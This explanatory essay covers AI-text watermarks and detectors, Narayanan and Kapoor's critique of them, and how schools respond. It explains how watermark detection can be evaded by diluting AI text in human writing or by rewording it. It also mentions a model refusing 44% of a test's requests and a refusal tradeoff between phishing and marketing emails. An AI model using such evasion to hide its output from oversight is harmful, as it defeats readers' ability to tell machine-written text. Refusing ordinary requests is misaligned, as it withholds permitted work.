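A detector can miss AI text inside a longer human text. Suppose a student adds the 200-token passage from the earlier example to 800 tokens of their own. About half of the student's tokens will be green by chance, so the whole essay will have about 550 green tokens out of 1,000. That gives a z of about 3.2, which is below the threshold. A detector would have to check the passage separately to catch it.

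A text with no detectable watermark may still have come from an AI. It may be too short, or someone may have reworded it. It may also come from an older model or another company's model. Each company has its own key, so Claude's detector can't recognise Gemini's watermark, and no shared service checks for them all. A teacher who ran ten companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would wrongly flag nearly 10% of human-written texts if the errors were independent.

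### Does watermarking make the writing worse?

Gruber mainly objected that watermarking would lower the quality of the text. He expects an AI tool to choose the best words it can, "not corrupt its output for the sake of watermarking". Carpenter also found it hard to see how a system could prefer some words for reasons other than quality without making the text worse.

The complaint is somewhat valid for the green-list scheme, which changes the model's probabilities, but much less so for SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary setting. Language models already pick at random among several acceptable words, and this watermark only changes the source of the randomness. One drawback is that, with a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike.

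Nemecek and colleagues generated answers to 500 prompts with and without the watermark. Perplexity changed by 0.3%, and an AI judge had almost no preference between the two versions. On 364 programming problems, one model did equally well with the watermark, while the other's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. Google found no difference in users' ratings across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, although it ran that comparison itself. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code, told Euractiv that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (her reply is summarised in Uuk 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). The worry that watermarks make prose worse therefore looks mostly mistaken, though the small loss on code deserves more testing.

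### Surveillance and outside checks

Carpenter also fears that watermarks could identify people. He cites Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor who went to prison for leaking a classified report, and writes that investigators traced her through tracking dots on the printed pages. He adds that nothing indicates Anthropic is tracking users in this way. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the chat.

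The published SynthID-Text method supports that account because its watermark carries no message. But a company could give each customer a different key and later check which key matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can show whether a company does this, so finding out would require an independent audit of its keys.

Even finding out whether a model has a watermark is difficult without the key. Desyatirikov asked Claude models to copy or assemble strings of digits and then pick a fruit from a list, because a watermark should make the digits affect the choice consistently. A published version of this test found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic said was watermarked. A redesigned test found a large effect, but the model refused 44% of the requests in an uneven pattern, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance.

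Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic had added the watermark to an older model, Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's choices now shifted in much the same pattern as Fable's, which they had not done in September. Haiku 4.5, also newly watermarked, still showed no such shift. Desyatirikov concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's behaviour, but that only Anthropic's detector can confirm it.

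That detector is in private preview. Anthropic offers access to eligible regulators, police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, among others. A university could apply for access to check a student's essay, but the student would have no obvious way to repeat the test and would have to contest the result through Anthropic.

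## How do these views fit his "snake oil" critique, and what does he want instead?

Narayanan has called AI cheating detectors snake oil, although they match only part of what he and Kapoor mean by the term. His doubts about watermarks fit better with their separate argument that misuse of AI is usually best stopped outside the model. Instead of either tool, he wants schools to change their assignments and platforms to get better at stopping fakes from spreading. His advice to schools has become harder to follow since he gave it in 2022.

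### What "AI snake oil" means

The name goes back to Clark Stanley, who promoted snake oil as a cure-all at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. Hendrix recounts that federal investigators later found mineral oil and what seemed to be beef fat in the product, but no snake oil.

Narayanan applied the phrase "snake oil" to AI in a 2019 talk at MIT, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. He was criticizing software marketed as able to judge job applicants from 30-second videos. He told WBUR (2024) that he had called such products "elaborate random number generators", and that his slides went viral when he put them online.

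According to Practical Ecommerce, the book defines snake oil strictly, as AI that cannot work as advertised. Narayanan told Princeton Engineering only that such AI "probably can't". The difference matters for detectors because an inaccurate product that later becomes accurate was never snake oil in the strict sense, however bad it was when people bought it.

They think most snake oil is predictive AI, which forecasts what people will do or what will happen to them, to guide decisions about them. Courts use it to decide who gets bail, and employers use it to decide whom to hire. Narayanan also described insurers that cut off hospital patients after a predicted number of days, even if they still needed care. He thinks the future is hard to predict, even with AI.

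Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or code. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it useful and say it has improved quickly, though people can still misuse it or trust it too much. They compare calling both kinds "AI" to using the word "vehicle" for bicycles, cars and spaceships.

### Are detectors snake oil?

Narayanan himself applied the snake oil critique to detectors in an April 2025 talk at MIT. According to Murray, in *How to spot real value in AI* (2025), he suggested asking whether a tool works as claimed and whether it could do harm even if it does. He gave cheating detectors as an example of a tool that fails, saying "They just don't work" and that this "very much feels like snake oil to me". Murray also mentions wrongly flagged students, especially non-native English speakers. Narayanan's judgment fits the detectors of 2023 much better than the best ones of 2026.

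Other similarities are inferences from his work. Companies sell both detectors and hiring software on accuracy figures that buyers can't easily check, and institutions use the scores to judge individuals. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, he and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A school that relies on a detector company's own tests runs a similar risk.

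Detectors also appeal to institutions under strain. Kapoor told Hendrix that snake oil is concentrated in fields such as teaching, insurance and banking. A detector gives a teacher with a pile of essays a quick answer, much as hiring software does for a company with thousands of applicants. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that about two-thirds of teachers were using detectors regularly by 2024.

A detector examines a text that already exists, unlike software that predicts a person's future. Whether a defendant will return to court depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, which no software can observe. Researchers can test a detector on texts whose origin they know and train it to make fewer mistakes, which is how detectors have improved.

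Detectors have more in common with the software that social media companies use to moderate posts, which the book treats separately. Kapoor told Hendrix that AI may easily solve narrow tasks such as spotting nudity in a picture, but that people still have to decide what a platform should allow. Narayanan's example was the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War, which Facebook took down. Facebook had specifically discussed the image and decided to ban it, though many people, including Narayanan, had assumed that the rules were misapplied. Some disputes over detectors are likewise about how much chatbot help the school allows.

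Narayanan's position seems to have shifted in this direction. In 2026, he argued that a detector that works could still do harm, because even a very accurate one would falsely accuse many students if schools checked everything. He had already made a similar argument about face recognition, telling the MIT audience that it is harmful partly because it now works so well. If detectors keep improving, "snake oil" will no longer describe them, but this objection will still apply.

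### Can anyone stop misuse at the source?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask an employee to click on a link. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse ordinary marketing emails. They make the same point about cheating, since a model usually can't distinguish homework from other tasks. They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

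They don't mention watermarks in that essay, so applying its argument to them is an inference, and only part of the argument carries over. A watermark would appear in both the marketing email and the phishing email, and in a student's essay whether or not the teacher had allowed AI. It also wouldn't expose their example of a propagandist who has AI summarise real news accurately and then adds the misleading context separately.

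Their main argument doesn't count against watermarks, though. Refusing a request requires guessing the user's purpose in advance, whereas a watermark goes on all output and leaves the judgment to someone who knows the context, such as the teacher who set the essay. This is similar to checking users' past queries for signs of misuse, which Narayanan and Kapoor call far easier than building safety into a model. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety measures in the model itself sometimes make sense and that blanket statements against them are unhelpful. Watermarking looks like a case where Cullen is right.

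AI-text detectors are even harder to reject on these grounds, because they already work outside the model, as email scanners do. But they have only the words to check, while email scanners can use other evidence. In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that phishing filters check the sender and look for harmful links or attachments, so rewording the message helps an attacker very little. A teacher who also checks a document's editing history similarly has evidence beyond the words.

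They also objected that watermarks do nothing about the hard part of disinformation, which is spreading it. They added that studies found no meaningful effect of Russian social media accounts on Americans' attitudes or votes in 2016.

A reader of their summary of *AI as Normal Technology* objected that AI could also tailor propaganda to each person and converse with them. The objection is reasonable, and in March 2024 they themselves described holding long, persuasive political conversations as a key bot capability for safety testers to explore. A year later they were still sceptical, and predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

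The point about distribution doesn't apply to homework. A student's essay has one reader, who has to read it anyway. Writing it was the hard part, and AI has made that almost effortless. By their own reasoning, homework is more like voice-cloning scams, which don't need a large audience either, than like disinformation.

*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't discuss watermarks or AI-text detectors. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, but they accept that training models to refuse harmful requests can "create friction against casual threat actors". Watermarks can create the same kind of friction.

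### What he wants from platforms and AI companies

The main proposal in the Knight essay is a shared database of digital fingerprints for media that fact-checkers have already identified as real, fake or deceptive. Once they identify a viral picture as fake, a platform can label or remove it, and any other platform where it turns up can recognise it immediately.

Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint doesn't depend on who made the picture or how. It would work on an old photograph with a false caption, which no AI watermark could catch. But somebody has to identify the fake first, and the fake image of a Pentagon explosion had moved the stock market before a fingerprint could help. Fingerprints would also be less useful for text, since AI can easily word every copy differently.

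Narayanan and Kapoor don't want fact-checkers and platforms to bear all the cost. They point to Stop NCII, a nonprofit that helps people get intimate images of themselves removed from several platforms. Facebook supported it with money and technology, and they suggest that AI companies could fund similar efforts against deepfakes. They call such funding a stopgap and also want higher taxes on AI companies to pay for public efforts to address the harms. In 2025 they suggested using these taxes to support journalism and the arts as well.

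If distribution is the bottleneck, these proposals fit the problem better than watermarks do. But they depend on platforms wanting to do the work, and a shared database wouldn't give them a reason to. According to the same essay, YouTube, Instagram and others had weakened their protections against misinformation before the 2024 election, and Twitter had wrecked its system for verifying accounts.

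### What he wants from schools

In the 2022 AI Snake Oil post on machine-written homework, Narayanan begins with how teachers responded to calculators. They mostly moved exercises meant to teach arithmetic into the classroom and banned calculators there, but eventually allowed them for problems where the arithmetic was incidental, such as one about gravity.

He would sort essays the same way, keeping those that teach writing or critical thinking, either in class or redesigned. Assignments such as "Write five good and bad things about biotech" could disappear, because he thinks they teach students almost nothing about biotech and no critical thinking.

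The comparison with calculators understates how much of a student's work a chatbot can do. A student using a calculator on a physics problem still has to work out what to calculate, but a chatbot can choose an essay's argument and write the whole essay. That makes it harder to find work that students can hand over without defeating the purpose of the assignment.

The advice to redesign essays to exploit "inherent limitations of language models that are unlikely to be fixed soon" has aged badly. PALNI's *Getting More Detailed*, a chapter of an open textbook for humanities teachers, gives the example of asking why a scholar, on a particular page of her book, calls a passage in Luke's gospel sensitive. ChatGPT "made a decent guess", even though a question that specific ought to be difficult for a chatbot.

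Moving essays into class doesn't depend on what AI can do, as long as students can't use it there. Some teachers did this early. Fortune (2023) reported that one instructor had students in her introductory courses write code by hand, and that colleagues in the humanities were going "back to the blue books", the booklets American students use for written exams. A computer science student told the magazine that this felt like going backwards but would force people to learn the material.

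In-class writing also takes up teaching time. If a course meets 28 times a term, four in-class essays use a seventh of its sessions. Students lose practice at researching and revising a long paper, which nobody can do in an hour. Timed writing may be hardest for people working in a second language, the group that early detectors treated worst. The textbook's chapter *Non-Solutions and Why They Don’t Work Well* includes handwritten exams as well as AI detection.

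Redesigning assignments takes time too, and Narayanan acknowledged that many teachers don't have it. He wrote that they usually set tedious essays because they are "underpaid and overworked", not because they are callous or incompetent. Teachers can set such essays quickly and mark them by scanning for keywords. His remedy would be hardest for the teachers with the least time, and he didn't suggest how to give them more.

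Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, goes further than Narayanan, saying that schools should stop policing AI and help students learn with it (Fowler, *Detecting AI may be impossible. That's a big problem for teachers*). Narayanan would still keep AI out of exercises meant to teach writing.

The alternative is to keep take-home writing and check it for AI. José Bowen and Edward Watson warned in Times Higher Education in 2024 that even good detection takes time, and that most teachers never wanted to be "enforcement officers". Checking can also backfire. *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026) describes a student who says she started using AI only after hearing that em dashes and other features of her style might trigger a detector.

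Joseph Reagle, who teaches a course on digital communication, gives the most detailed account of enforcement. For *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It* (2026), he ran Pangram on 578 short reading responses his students had written since 2019. It flagged none of the 278 written before ChatGPT's release, a result similar to those of other tests on older writing. It flagged 6% as AI-written or mixed in 2023, and that share rose unevenly to 42% in autumn 2025.

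In spring 2026 Reagle told students that he was checking every response with Pangram. He also required links to version histories, gave AI-written work a zero and reported students who lied about it. The flagged share fell from 42% (21 of 50 sampled responses) to 6% (3 of 50). The decline is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that students were doing their own work. Reagle says some may have become better at hiding AI use. An unprecedented number had also dropped his courses in the first week that year, after he explained the policy, so the remaining students may have been less inclined to cheat.

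Reagle also received his worst student evaluations since at least 2019, and decided that the arrangement "isn't tenable". He plans to stop requiring well-written responses. Students will share a question, insight or connection from each reading, and he will move much of the assessment to in-class quizzes. Narayanan had hoped to protect writing by moving it into the classroom, but Reagle's students will do less of it.
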